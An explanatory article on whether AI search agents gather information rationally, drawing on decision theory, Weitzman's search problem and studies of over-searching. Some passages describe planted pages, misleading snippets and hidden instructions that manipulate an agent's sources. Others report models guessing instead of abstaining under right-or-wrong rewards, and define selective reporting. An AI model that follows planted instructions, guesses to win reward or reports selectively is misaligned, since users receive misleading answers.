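# Whether AI agents gather information rationally, and how their choice of sources can be manipulated

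## How an AI agent looks things up

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It calls a tool, reads the result, and then either calls another tool or answers. The tool may be a search engine, a database or any other program that accepts requests from the model, and each request is a tool call. The main consumer chatbots now work this way. When someone asks ChatGPT or Claude about a rail strike or a drug interaction, the model decides whether to search the web, what to search for, which pages to read and when it has read enough.

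Two older bodies of theory offer standards for judging those choices. Decision theory defines the value of information as how much better the agent expects its decision to be with a piece of information than without it, before subtracting the resources used to get it. Foraging theory, from ecology, describes when an animal should leave a patch where food is running out and look for another. Simple versions of both leave out other people's interest in what the agent finds, which matters a great deal on the web.

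### From a question to an answer

Suppose a homeowner in Scotland asks an agent how large a grant the government pays for a heat pump this year. The model first decides whether to search. It may have learned a figure in training, but that figure could be out of date. According to Search Engine Land, ChatGPT answers from stored knowledge by default and searches the web when the user asks for sources, the question concerns recent events, or the model lacks confidence. Grant rates change with budgets, so this question should prompt a search.

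Next the model writes a query. The homeowner may have typed a whole paragraph, with the age of the house and a complaint about last winter's bills, and the model has to shorten it to a few words. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes chatbot conversations that users donated. Nearly 80% of the users' messages had more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 15.

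The search engine returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, a web address and a snippet, which is a short summary of the page. The agent has not opened any of the pages yet, and the snippets may contain very little information. *InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent built together with its search tools. The raw snippets from its search engine were about 20 words long. The researchers judged this too short, so they had a second language model write a fuller snippet from the text of the page, up to 128 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). To read further, the agent calls a separate tool that opens the page. This tool returns a single excerpt of roughly 2,000 tokens, the passage that best matches the page's title, so the agent may see only a small part of a long document.

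Whatever the search returns goes into the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time, alongside its own notes on what to do next. Suppose a snippet from a government page gives one amount, a snippet from an installer's site gives a higher one, and a snippet from a newspaper mentions a change in April. The agent can open the government page, search again for the April change, or stop and answer. *Web search tool*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes the same cycle for Claude. The model decides when to search, and the system runs the search and returns the results. These steps may repeat many times within one request before Claude writes an answer that cites its sources.

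In this loop, the agent chooses whether to search, what to ask, which source or tool to use, and when to stop. It can make any one of these choices badly while making the others well.

An agent that gives last year's grant amount from memory has under-searched, meaning it skipped a search worth doing. One that looks up the boiling point of water has probably over-searched. If the query leaves out the word "Scotland", the agent may read accurate pages about the English scheme, and reading them carefully won't correct the mistake. An agent with a good query can still choose the installer's figure over the government's, or run a general web search when an official database would have answered the question directly.

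It is harder to judge when to stop, because stopping too early and searching too long can both look reasonable at the time. The agent might stop at the first snippet with a number in it, or keep opening pages that repeat a number it has already found. Developers who use Anthropic's tool can cap the number of searches, and the size of the context also limits how long the agent can continue. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of their model on example searches with at least ten tool calls each and another on shorter examples. They tested both on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The version trained on long examples made 37 calls per question and ran out of context in 80% of cases, yet it answered 7.1% of the questions correctly. The other version made about nine calls per question and answered 2.8% correctly.

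### Stored and retrieved knowledge

A model's stored knowledge, which researchers call parametric, is information encoded in the model's numerical parameters during training. It stops at a cutoff date and comes without sources, so when a model recalls a grant figure, the user has no page to check it against. Retrieved knowledge is text that a tool adds to the context during the conversation. It has an address and often a date, and it can be newer than anything in the training data, which is the main reason to give a model a search tool.

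Retrieved text is also easier to tamper with than what a model remembers from training. Someone only has to publish a page that a search engine ranks well for the right query, rather than get material into the training data and wait for the next model.

Most answers that involve a search mix stored knowledge with retrieved information, and the reader can't easily tell which is which. Amani and colleagues split such answers into single claims and looked for support in the pages that the search had returned. More than 15% of the claims had none, so they presumably came from stored knowledge. An AI judge rated ChatGPT's unsupported claims 2.84 out of 5 on average for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims with a supporting citation right beside them. This comparison probably understates how accurate stored knowledge is in general, because the model had chosen to search in all of these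 conversations, and it was likely to do so where its stored knowledge was poor.

How often chatbots search depends a good deal on what counts as a search. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes Adam Fry, who leads the consumer version of ChatGPT at OpenAI, as saying that ChatGPT's volume of search-like queries is roughly one-fifth of Google's. Fry counted every question that leads to a web search. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026), he did not say where his figure for Google came from, so the ratio is best treated as rough.

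Total volume is a poor guide to the share of conversations that involve a search. MediaPost's *Search Fills The Gaps For AI Chat* reports estimates of that share by the analytics firm Semrush, based on records of Americans' browsing between October 2024 and February 2026. The proportion of ChatGPT sessions with search enabled varied between 15% and 66.3%, and it fell every month from November 2025 to the end of the period. In the donated conversations, the model searched in about 6% of ChatGPT turns, a turn being one message and its reply. The session figures can be higher because a session can hold many turns and need not use search in each of them, even when search is enabled. The donated conversations also reach back to years when ChatGPT seldom searched. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports that one in five consumer messages to ChatGPT now seeks information, but this measures what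 users want, and the model can meet some of those requests from memory.

### What deep research adds

In the donated conversations, an ordinary chatbot search was short, averaging about two queries per message on Claude and between four and five on Grok. "Deep research" systems, which OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and xAI all sell, run the same loop for far longer. The model draws up a plan, breaks the question into parts, follows leads from one page to the next and then combines the findings. An older technique, retrieval-augmented generation, typically fetches passages by a fixed procedure and gives them to the model, whereas a deep research agent uses what it has just read to decide what to fetch next. An early mistake can therefore misdirect the rest of the search.

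Training such an agent requires questions that a short search cannot answer. Zhang and colleagues made theirs by taking facts from Wikipedia and making them vaguer, so that an agent could not answer from memory or with a single query. For example, "Albert Einstein" became "a famous physicist", and 1992 became the early 1990s. OpenAI's o3 model, which they used to produce example searches, needed about 20 tool calls per question on average.

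They first trained their own model to imitate those examples. Then they applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the same question several times and training strengthens the behavior that led to a reward. Each attempt received a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The model learned to call its tools more often, and a version trained without the imitation stage repeated the same queries more. Apart from limiting the length of each attempt, the training did not penalize searching.

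### Who can influence the evidence

By the time the homeowner reads an answer, several parties have had a hand in it, most of them out of sight.

Before an agent sees any results, a search engine typically cuts millions of pages down to a few hundred with a quick, coarse match, then ranks those with a slower, more accurate model and keeps about ten. *A Survey of Large Language Model Empowered Agents for Recommendation and Search* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a last step, in which the provider adjusts the list for aims such as freshness, diversity and its own business goals. The agent sees only the final list, and outsiders may not know which provider produced it. For example, ChatGPT's search probably relies heavily on Microsoft's Bing, alongside OpenAI's own index, according to a 凤凰网 report citing The Verge.

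The search tool a provider supplies can make a large difference to the result. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with a simple tool that searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and the model answered 1.0% of the BrowseComp questions with that tool. When they gave the same model their own search tool, with no further training, it answered 6.7%. Developers who build products on a model can also restrict its searches with lists of web domains.

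Page owners write the text and decide whether a program may read it. Nearly 15% of websites kept their main text from InfoAgent's crawler, the program that fetches pages. For those sites, the agent had to rely on the search engine's 20-word snippet. Many owners also have something to sell. The heat-pump installer would like the grant to sound generous, and may have written the page with search engines in mind.

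An attacker goes further and publishes a planted page, which is a page meant to change what agents conclude. There is no sharp line between marketing and attack, and a company that writes a "comparison" of heat pumps so that chatbots will recommend its own model is somewhere near the border.

The agent shapes the evidence at every step by choosing which snippets to follow up and which findings to mention. Recent versions of Anthropic's search tool let Claude write and run code that filters the results before they reach its context. This saves space, but it also means that Claude discards some results without reading them. If the agent's final report leaves out findings so that true statements add up to a false picture, the agent has engaged in selective reporting.

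The overseer comes last and is the person or system that judges the agent's work. The overseer often has only the evidence that the agent supplied, but it can influence the agent through what it asks to see and what it rewards. An overseer who checks only the final figure gives the agent no reason to show how it reached that figure.

### What "rational" means for a search

An agent searches rationally when its choices serve the user's goal, given what it knows at the time and the drawbacks of searching. These include query fees, the user's waiting time, space in the context and the risk of picking up something false. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on how it turns out. The right amount of searching depends on what the user is trying to do. A homeowner who is idly curious about heat pumps needs one decent source, but if the same homeowner is about to sign a contract, the agent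 should open the official page and check its date.

So the quality of an agent's search doesn't determine whether its answer is right. Suppose the official page gives the correct grant only 95% of the time, because the government is sometimes slow to update it, and installers' sites give it 70% of the time. An agent that copies the first installer's figure it sees will still usually be right, and on any single question it may do better than an agent that checks the official page. Telling the two agents apart requires either a large number of questions or a record of what each one did. Amani and colleagues make a similar point about research on search agents, where good final scores don't show whether the models reason soundly at each step or just reach the right answer.

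Reinforcement learning on final answers runs into the same difficulty. If the training questions include misleading sources, an agent earns more reward over thousands of questions by relying on the official page than on the installer's site, so training should eventually favour the official page. If every page in the training environment is accurate, the agent gains nothing by checking who wrote it.

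## What a piece of information is worth

To choose its searches rationally, an agent has to put a value on a page before opening it. Raiffa and Schlaifer developed a method for this in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), for sampling problems in which someone must decide how much to test before acting. Ronald Howard's 1966 work is also commonly cited for the idea that information gets its value from improving a decision.

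In the homeowner example, the agent remembers a grant figure and is 70% sure that it is still correct. A right answer scores +1, a wrong one scores −1, and abstaining (declining to give a definite answer) scores 0. Answering at once therefore has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40.

Suppose the agent can first run a check that is right 90% of the time, such as reading a log that shows whether the scheme's rate has changed but not the new amount. In 63% of cases (0.7 × 0.9), the remembered figure is correct and the check confirms it. In another 3% (0.3 × 0.1), the figure is wrong but the check still confirms it. A confirming result raises the agent's confidence to 95%, so it answers. A contradicting result lowers its confidence to 21%, and since it has no other figure to offer, it should abstain. The agent's expected score is 0.63 − 0.03 = 0.60 with the check and 0.40 without it, so the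 check is worth 0.20.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the general calculation for language-model agents in a form close to this:

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b | y) − V(b)

Here θ is the fact the agent is unsure about (whether the remembered figure is correct), and b(θ) is the probability it gives each possibility. U(θ, a) is the payoff of taking act a when θ is the case. V(b) is the expected payoff of the best act on present beliefs, 0.40 in the example. In the second line, q is the check, y is a possible result, p(y) is the probability the agent gives that result, and b | y is its beliefs after seeing it. The first sum runs over the possibilities and the second over the results. Dong and colleagues then subtract the cost of asking, and their agent asks only if the difference is positive. The homeowner's agent should make the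 check if it costs less than 0.20.

If the agent starts out 95% sure, the same check is worth nothing.

| Confidence before | Result of the check | Chance of that result | Confidence after | Payoff if it answers | Payoff if it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | confirms | 66% | 95% | +0.91 | 0 |
| 70% | contradicts | 34% | 21% | −0.59 | 0 |
| 95% | confirms | 86% | 99% | +0.99 | 0 |
| 95% | contradicts | 14% | 68% | +0.36 | 0 |

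Even after a contradicting result, the second agent is 68% sure of its figure and still does better by answering. Because it answers whatever the check shows, its expected payoff stays at 0.90. With these payoffs, the check is worth the most, 0.40, to an agent that is 50% sure. Its value falls steadily as confidence rises, reaching zero at 90%.

The value of a check depends on the payoffs as well as the agent's confidence. Suppose the homeowner is about to sign a contract, and a wrong answer has a payoff of −5 instead of −1. The 95%-sure agent would then abstain after a contradicting result, which makes the check worth 0.13. The value also depends on which acts are available. Suppose the payoffs are the original ones but there are only two possible grant amounts. A contradicting result would then point to the other amount, so the 70%-sure agent could switch its answer instead of abstaining,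 and the check would be worth 0.40.

### Learning something without deciding better

The 95%-sure agent does learn something from the check, and a different measure registers it. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a measure for experiments whose object is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. It builds on Claude Shannon's entropy, which puts a number on uncertainty:

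H(b) = −Σ b(θ) × log₂ b(θ)

Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The expected information gain of a check is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result:

EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ p(y) × H(b | y)

For the 70%-sure agent, entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.43 bits on average, a gain of 0.46 after rounding. For the 95%-sure agent, it falls from 0.29 to 0.17, a gain of 0.12. Almost any relevant page reduces uncertainty a little, and the formula doesn't include payoffs. An agent can therefore use expected information gain to rank two checks, but not to decide whether either is worth running.

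A fact can sound important but have no value for a decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks in which a human or simulated operator knows things that the agent's records leave out. An optimization program works out which of these things would change the best plan. One task is to blend candy for the highest profit, and two of the ingredient prices on record are out of date. The old glucose syrup price makes the highest achievable profit appear to be $3,250 instead of $2,800, but the best blend is the same at either price, so an agent gains nothing by asking for the current one. Correcting the other outdated price, for maltose, does change the best blend.

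Tang and colleagues also planted "twins", which are worded like the useful facts but don't change the best plan. The four language models they tested uncovered 39–52% of the useful facts and 32–41% of the twins. This small difference suggests that the models chose what to uncover largely by topic and much less by whether it would change the plan.

### Why free evidence cannot hurt an ideal agent

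In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct given its evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the answers. The best known is from the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that an ideal agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it acts. Frank Ramsey had sketched much the same proof in the 1920s without publishing it, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

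The homeowner's numbers show why looking never comes out worse on average. Answering without the check earns 0.40, made up of +0.60 from the cases the check would have confirmed and −0.20 from the cases it would have contradicted. An agent that looks no longer has to take the same act in both groups, so it can keep the 0.60 and replace the −0.20 with 0. At worst, it can ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state, and so can always do at least as well as with one regime for the whole country. The gain is zero only when the same act is best after every result, as it was for the 95%-sure agent.

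The theorem doesn't require evidence that settles a question for certain, which web pages rarely provide. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms shows that it still holds when an observation only shifts the agent's probabilities, provided the agent regards the coming shift as genuine learning. The agent's current confidence must then equal the average of the confidence levels it might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is, so an agent that expects a search to raise its confidence on average has made a mistake. The 70%-sure agent meets this requirement because it has a 66% chance of ending up 95% sure and a 34% chance of ending up 21% sure, which averages to 70%.

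The theorem rests on several conditions, and each of them can fail.

Looking must use no money, time or context. Otherwise the agent again has to compare what it would use with the value of the information.

Gathering information must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. An agent that tests a single-use download link uses up the link in the same way. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds the example of a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and first looks up the novel's ending, which is accurate and free information but spoils the novel.

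The agent must also update its beliefs correctly and act on them, and it must know in advance that it will. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is offered an experiment. His captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, so he has good reason to refuse it. A web page with hidden instructions that change how an agent interprets what it finds would put the agent in a similar position.

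In a stranger counterexample from Schwarz, a reliable predictor has put either $1 in a black box, if she expected the agent to look out of the window before choosing a box, or $2 in a white box, if she didn't. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box and expects $1. If it looks, it becomes convinced that she foresaw this and takes the black box, which beforehand was worth only 50 cents on average. Schwarz concludes that the agent should not look, assuming causal decision theory, which judges acts only by what they cause. Looking does harm here because the predictor's guess about whether the agent would look has already affected the payoffs.

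Ahmed and Salow's own case needs no predictor. The hand of an unmarked clock can point in any of 60 directions, and a glance narrows it down to three neighbouring positions. If the hand is at 53, the agent is left with 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the agent pays 60 cents for a bet on "even" that would return a dollar, and it loses. The agent loses in the same way at every position, so it would have done better not to look. The example assumes that the agent spreads its confidence fairly evenly over the three positions. It also depends on the disputed claim that one can have evidence without knowing exactly what that evidence is. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, identify a less exotic gap. They show that the theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, so an agent that can only say it is between 60% and 80% sure loses the guarantee.

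### When the check is a coin flip

On the web, the most important condition is that the agent correctly understands how the evidence was produced. Suppose the log of scheme changes is a fake that confirms or contradicts the figure at random, but the agent believes the log is right 90% of the time. Half the time the log confirms the figure, so the agent answers and is right 70% of the time, as it would have been without the log. The other half of the time, it abstains for no reason. Its true expected payoff is therefore 0.20, half of the 0.40 it would get without checking. Checking the log has lowered its expected payoff by 0.20, although the agent believes it has gained 0.20.

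Good's theorem still holds here. As Ahmed and Salow note, it concerns only the improvement the agent expects, given its beliefs before looking. If those beliefs are wrong about the source, the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about what the agent will actually earn. An agent that knew the log was random would ignore it and keep its 0.40. Ahmed and Salow also cite earlier work by John Geanakoplos, in which taking a signal at face value is one of the mental shortcuts that make free information harmful.

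If the check is right a fraction r of the time but the agent still treats it as 90% accurate, the agent's actual payoff is r − 0.3. This equals the payoff from not checking when r = 0.70, so a less accurate source makes the agent worse off. A source that is always wrong gives a payoff of −0.30, because the agent abstains whenever its answer is right and gives its answer whenever it is wrong. If the agent knew the source was always wrong, it could reverse the results and have a perfect check, worth 0.30.

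The agent that is 95% sure loses nothing to a single fake check, because no result would have changed its answer. Agents that would gain the most from an accurate source are also the most vulnerable to a false one, because what they read can change their answers.

An agent with a long record can sometimes detect a fake source. Over many questions on which the agent is 70% sure, a real check would contradict it 34% of the time and a coin flip 50% of the time. A careful manipulator could match the real check's rate by confirming the agent's answer at random 66% of the time. The agent's true payoff would then be about 0.26, and it could expose the source only by comparing the source's answers with those it later learned were correct.

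### Which source to open first

An agent usually has several sources and must choose the order in which to consult them. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves a version of this, which Weitzman called Pandora's problem. Each of several closed boxes holds an unknown reward. The searcher knows how likely each possible reward is in each box, pays a fee for every box she opens, and keeps only the best reward she finds.

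Weitzman gives each box a single number, its reservation price. This is the size of a sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. Without delays it is the value z that solves

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

where c is the fee, x is the unknown reward and E is the expected value. The best policy is to open the box with the highest reservation price, and to stop once the best reward in hand exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

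In Weitzman's example, a company can research two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to research and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and will save 240 with a probability of 0.2, and otherwise nothing. The company should research omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, saves more on average (77.5 against 48) and can't fail completely. Without the interest and delays in Weitzman's version, alpha's reservation price is 70 and omega's is 140, and the company earns 78 on average if it starts with omega and 75 if it starts with alpha. With interest and delays, those averages fall to 56.3 and 55.9.

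*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains why. A searcher who opens the safer box first will open the other one whatever she finds, so the first box doesn't help her decide what to do next. If she opens the risky box first and it pays off, she can stop.

When every source might hold the same fact, the agent can follow a simpler rule and start with the source that has the highest chance of success per unit of effort. If the official grants page has a 60% chance of giving the figure and takes one tool call, while an archive has a 90% chance and takes three, the agent should open the official page first.

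Because the searcher can always fall back on something else, the bad outcomes in a box don't affect its place in the order. A page that is usually worthless but occasionally has a superb answer should be opened early. This rule is sound when the agent's estimates are accurate. But an AI agent bases its estimates largely on snippets, so anyone who can make a snippet overstate what a page contains can move that page up the order. Weitzman's searcher also sees the true reward when she opens a box, while an agent that opens a page sees only what someone chose to write there.

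Weitzman acknowledges that the rule easily fails. If the company could research only one technology, it should choose alpha, so a developer's cap on the number of searches can change which source the agent should open. The rule also requires the boxes to be independent, but web pages often copy one another, so reading one changes what the agent should expect from the rest. Weitzman thought it plausible that a box closely related to the others should be opened earlier, but found no simple rule for how much earlier.

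### Looking more than one step ahead

Two checks can be worth something together even when each is worth nothing alone. The agent that was 95% sure gained nothing from a single check that was right 90% of the time. Suppose it can also make a second check that is equally accurate, with errors independent of the first. If both contradict the remembered figure, the agent's confidence falls to 19% and it abstains. This happens in 5% of cases, and being able to abstain in them raises the expected payoff by 0.031.

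If each check subtracts 0.01 from the agent's utility, an agent that looks one step ahead never starts, because it expects no gain from a single check. An agent that looks two steps ahead runs the first check and needs the second only after a contradiction, which happens 14% of the time. Its checks subtract 0.0114 on average, less than the improvement of 0.031 they bring.

Many measures of information have diminishing returns, so each new observation helps less than the one before. In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2014) proved that the value of information can lack this property even in very simple probability models, because an agent may need several observations before it has reason to change its mind. Tang and colleagues found an example in a task about planning shared rides. They measured how much the safest plan could lose if the agent didn't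 know a given fact, as a fraction of the best plan's cost. A 25-minute limit on ride times scored 0 for an agent that knew only the records and 0.141 for an agent that knew all the other missing facts. The score for one vehicle's return deadline instead fell from 0.353 to 0.007.

Two fake sources can also do harm that one alone cannot. If both checks are coin flips, the agent that is 95% sure abstains a quarter of the time, which lowers its true payoff from 0.90 to about 0.68 before costs.

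Designers usually assume that only one more test will take place, rather than having the agent look further ahead. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) explain why in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*: an exact answer has to consider every possible sequence of observations, which soon becomes impossible to compute. They offer an approximation that uses the statistical regularities of large samples. Krause and Guestrin conclude that the best plan is impractical to compute for models much more complex than a simple chain of variables.

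Even the one-step version takes work to compute. Dong and colleagues have a language model propose questions, imagine the possible replies to each, and re-estimate its beliefs after every imagined reply. To keep this manageable, they restrict the agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. An agent weighing five queries with four possible results each would have to imagine 20 updates before its first search, and another 400 if it looked a second step ahead. When a search takes less effort than that, the agent may as well run it. A rational agent will therefore often use a rough rule, so an agent whose choices depart from the formula isn't necessarily searching badly.

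### Searches with no decision behind them

The formula requires a list of acts and a payoff for each, and many users supply neither. Someone who asks an agent to "find out about heat pumps" may have no decision in mind. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, discusses the same problem in science, where researchers can't normally be expected to know the utility of their results. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, raise it for agents that conduct interviews, in fields such as recruiting, journalism and oral history. They argue that using expected information gain doesn't solve the problem. Asking job candidates whether they would relocate and whether they prefer coffee or tea can each yield one bit, but only the first answer is of much use to a recruiter.

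Bernardo replies that information gain is itself a decision measure. If the agent's only act is to report how confident it is, and its payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, then the value of information equals the expected information gain. For the 95%-sure agent, the check that was worth nothing for choosing an answer is worth 0.12 for reporting an accurate confidence. DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information*, likewise argues that the distinction between measures with and without a utility function is less sharp than it looks. Bernardo's argument covers an agent whose job is to tell the user how sure to be. It doesn't help with the coffee question, because a logarithmic score rewards a bit of information about coffee as much as a bit about relocation.

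The coffee example slightly understates how well decision theory applies, though. Relocation matters more because the recruiter is going to decide whom to hire. In many open-ended searches, the agent can guess which decisions the user might face and weigh each fact by how many of them it could affect. A homeowner reading about heat pumps may be wondering whether to buy one, when to apply for the grant and which installer to use. The grant's closing date is worth more to them than the history of the compressor, because it could affect at least two of those decisions and the history affects none.

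That reply is weakest for discoveries nobody could have planned for. De Lima and Yang give the example of an interviewer who learns that a candidate once worked at NASA, which opens an unplanned line of questions. In such cases the agent has to judge for itself what is worth pursuing. De Lima and Yang asked 11 language models whether each of 142 short arguments was worth pursuing under each of 71 objectives, and most of the correlations between pairs of models were between 0.20 and 0.60. So when the user names no decision, what the agent looks into depends a good deal on which model is running it.

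## Deciding whether to search

Under the value-of-information standard, an agent should search when it expects the improvement in its answer to justify the resources the search uses. Testing whether it did so requires an answer from memory and an answer after a search, but the agent normally produces only one. Researchers therefore rerun the same questions, turning search off to identify searches that made no difference (over-searching) and forcing a search where the agent chose not to make one to detect under-searching.

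### Questions without answers

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,188 questions, half answerable and half not, and matched the two halves for length and subject so that a model couldn't tell them apart by style. "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" has an answer, while "How many eggs do tigers lay?" rests on a false premise. Other unanswerable questions ask about things nobody knows yet, such as the winner of the 2030 World Cup, or leave out something essential, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the American state. The right response to any of the unanswerable questions is to abstain, which here includes asking what the user meant.

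Nine models answered the questions from memory and then again with a tool that could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question. On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions by 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones by 7.0 points, from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%.

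Every model improved by at least ten points, but the loss was uneven. One small model, Hermes3-3B, fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, though Kimi-K2 rose slightly. Search also did not cause most of the failures to abstain. On questions like the one about Georgia, the models abstained only 27.7% of the time when answering from memory and 22.0% with search.

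To compare costs, Xie and colleagues convert everything a model does into tokens:

cost = tokens generated + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

Tokens per correctness is the weighted token total for all responses divided by the number of correct ones, counting a correct abstention as correct. For example, a 200-token answer that required one search and 2,000 tokens of reading counts as 1,200 tokens (200 for the answer, 500 for the search and 500 for the reading). If half of such answers are correct, tokens per correctness is 2,400. Across the nine models, the average rose from 382 without search to 765 with it.

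The weights are supposed to reflect commercial prices, but the weight on searches looks far too low. Xie and colleagues cite $0.60 per million generated tokens and $5 per thousand searches. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 generated tokens, but the formula counts it as only 500. The formula also treats a wrong answer and a needless abstention as equally bad, which would not suit a homeowner about to sign a contract.

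For six of the models, the researchers also counted unnecessary searches. They took the questions each model had answered correctly and cut its searches short, one at a time, to find the smallest number that still led to a correct answer. The models made 0.62 searches per question on average when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%, or roughly one unnecessary search for every four questions. This calculation relies on hindsight. An agent that already has the right answer often can't be sure of it, so a search that only confirms the answer may have been worth making.

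### What makes models search more

To see what makes the problem worse, Xie and colleagues varied several conditions, including the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini. When they raised it from low to high, answer accuracy went from 74.1% to 74.6% and abstention from 46.6% to 45.4%. With about 600 questions of each kind, those changes amount to a few questions and could be chance. Tokens per correct response nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492, but that count includes the longer reasoning, so the increase doesn't show that the model searched more. The deep research version of o4-mini used 38,900 tokens per correct response, 221 times as many as GPT-4o-mini without search.

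Noisy sources had a clearer effect. When the researchers replaced Wikipedia with a general collection of web pages that lacked Wikipedia's text, tokens per correctness rose 3.6-fold, which they attribute to repeated searching. Answer accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, and abstention barely changed. Searching again after a poor result is often sensible, so the extra tokens weren't all wasted. Live web search produced the highest answer accuracy, 72.3%, and the lowest abstention, 46.5%. Abstention may have been lower because the open web has pages that seem to answer almost any question.

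Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a fixed final question preceded by up to eight others. When the earlier questions all had answers, the model became less likely to abstain on the final one. When none of them did, abstention held steady or improved slightly. In both cases, the cost rose with the length of the conversation.

### Why search might discourage abstention

Xie and colleagues propose that the documents are part of the problem. People seldom write that something is unknown, so a model that finds no answer may conclude that it hasn't searched hard enough. A language model sorted the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that suggested there was none. For unanswerable questions, only 13–22% of the documents suggested there was no answer. GPT-4o-mini abstained 18.0% of the time when it found only supporting documents and 91.1% of the time when it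 found only documents suggesting there was none.

This is a correlation, and the questions in the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, a search about a famous unsolved problem brings up pages that describe it as unsolved, but a model would probably have abstained on that question anyway. When the researchers added ten artificial documents for each question, all stating that no answer was available, abstention rose by only 3.6 points. They suggest that the new documents ranked too low for the models to see many of them, so the experiment does not settle the cause.

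*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents with a search tool that can refuse to answer and explain why. One agent was Search-R1, a small open model trained to use a search engine. Even when the tool refused every time it should have, Search-R1 abstained in no more than 0.8% of the cases where abstaining was right. A shortage of documents saying "nobody knows" therefore can't be the main cause of Search-R1's failure to abstain. Its training is a more likely cause. According to *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing was always at least as good as abstaining.

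Prompts made a bigger difference than added documents. When Xie and colleagues told six models that they could abstain if a question had no answer, average abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2%. Showing the models examples of good abstention raised it to 63.4%, and having them first assess whether the question was answerable raised it to 61.5%. Each of these prompts lowered answer accuracy by less than two points and also reduced tokens per correctness. These gains are larger than the average loss from search, so much of the failure depended on how the models interpreted their instructions. Even with examples, they still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites AbstentionBench, an earlier test on 35,000 unanswerable questions, in which neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning solved the problem.

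All the models Xie and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and some from 2024, so they are several generations old. Their exact rates are weak evidence of how current agents behave.

### Four newer models on the same prompts

Amani and colleagues compared newer models on 1,000 opening messages from their donated ChatGPT conversations. Half had triggered a search in the original conversation. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of the 1,000 messages and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The researchers then reran the searched prompts with search switched off, and a language model rated the factuality of each answer out of 5.

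| Model | Prompts searched | Factuality with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts it chose not to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Search clearly helped three of the models. Claude's completeness score rose slightly with search, from 3.30 to 3.47, but its answers became slightly less factual and less relevant. This suggests that many of its searches were unnecessary, although some may have helped a lot without moving the average over 825 prompts much. Grok searched nearly as often and gained half a point in factuality, so a high search rate doesn't prove that a model searches too much. In a check on 30 answers, the automated factuality score was within one point of the human annotators' median only two-thirds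 of the time, so a difference as small as Claude's is weak evidence.

The four models agreed more on when to search than their totals suggest. Going by the published figures, all four searched on about 129 of the 140 prompts where GPT-5.3-chat did. If they had chosen independently, that number would have been about 52. The models seem to rank prompts similarly by how much they need a search, but to have very different thresholds for searching.

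Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognizing when they don't need to search, because their answers scored highest on the prompts where they didn't search. But those prompts may have been easier. The main comparison also doesn't include forced searches on those prompts, so it can't directly measure whether models search too little. For example, an answer that scored 3.97 from memory might have scored 4.5 with a search.

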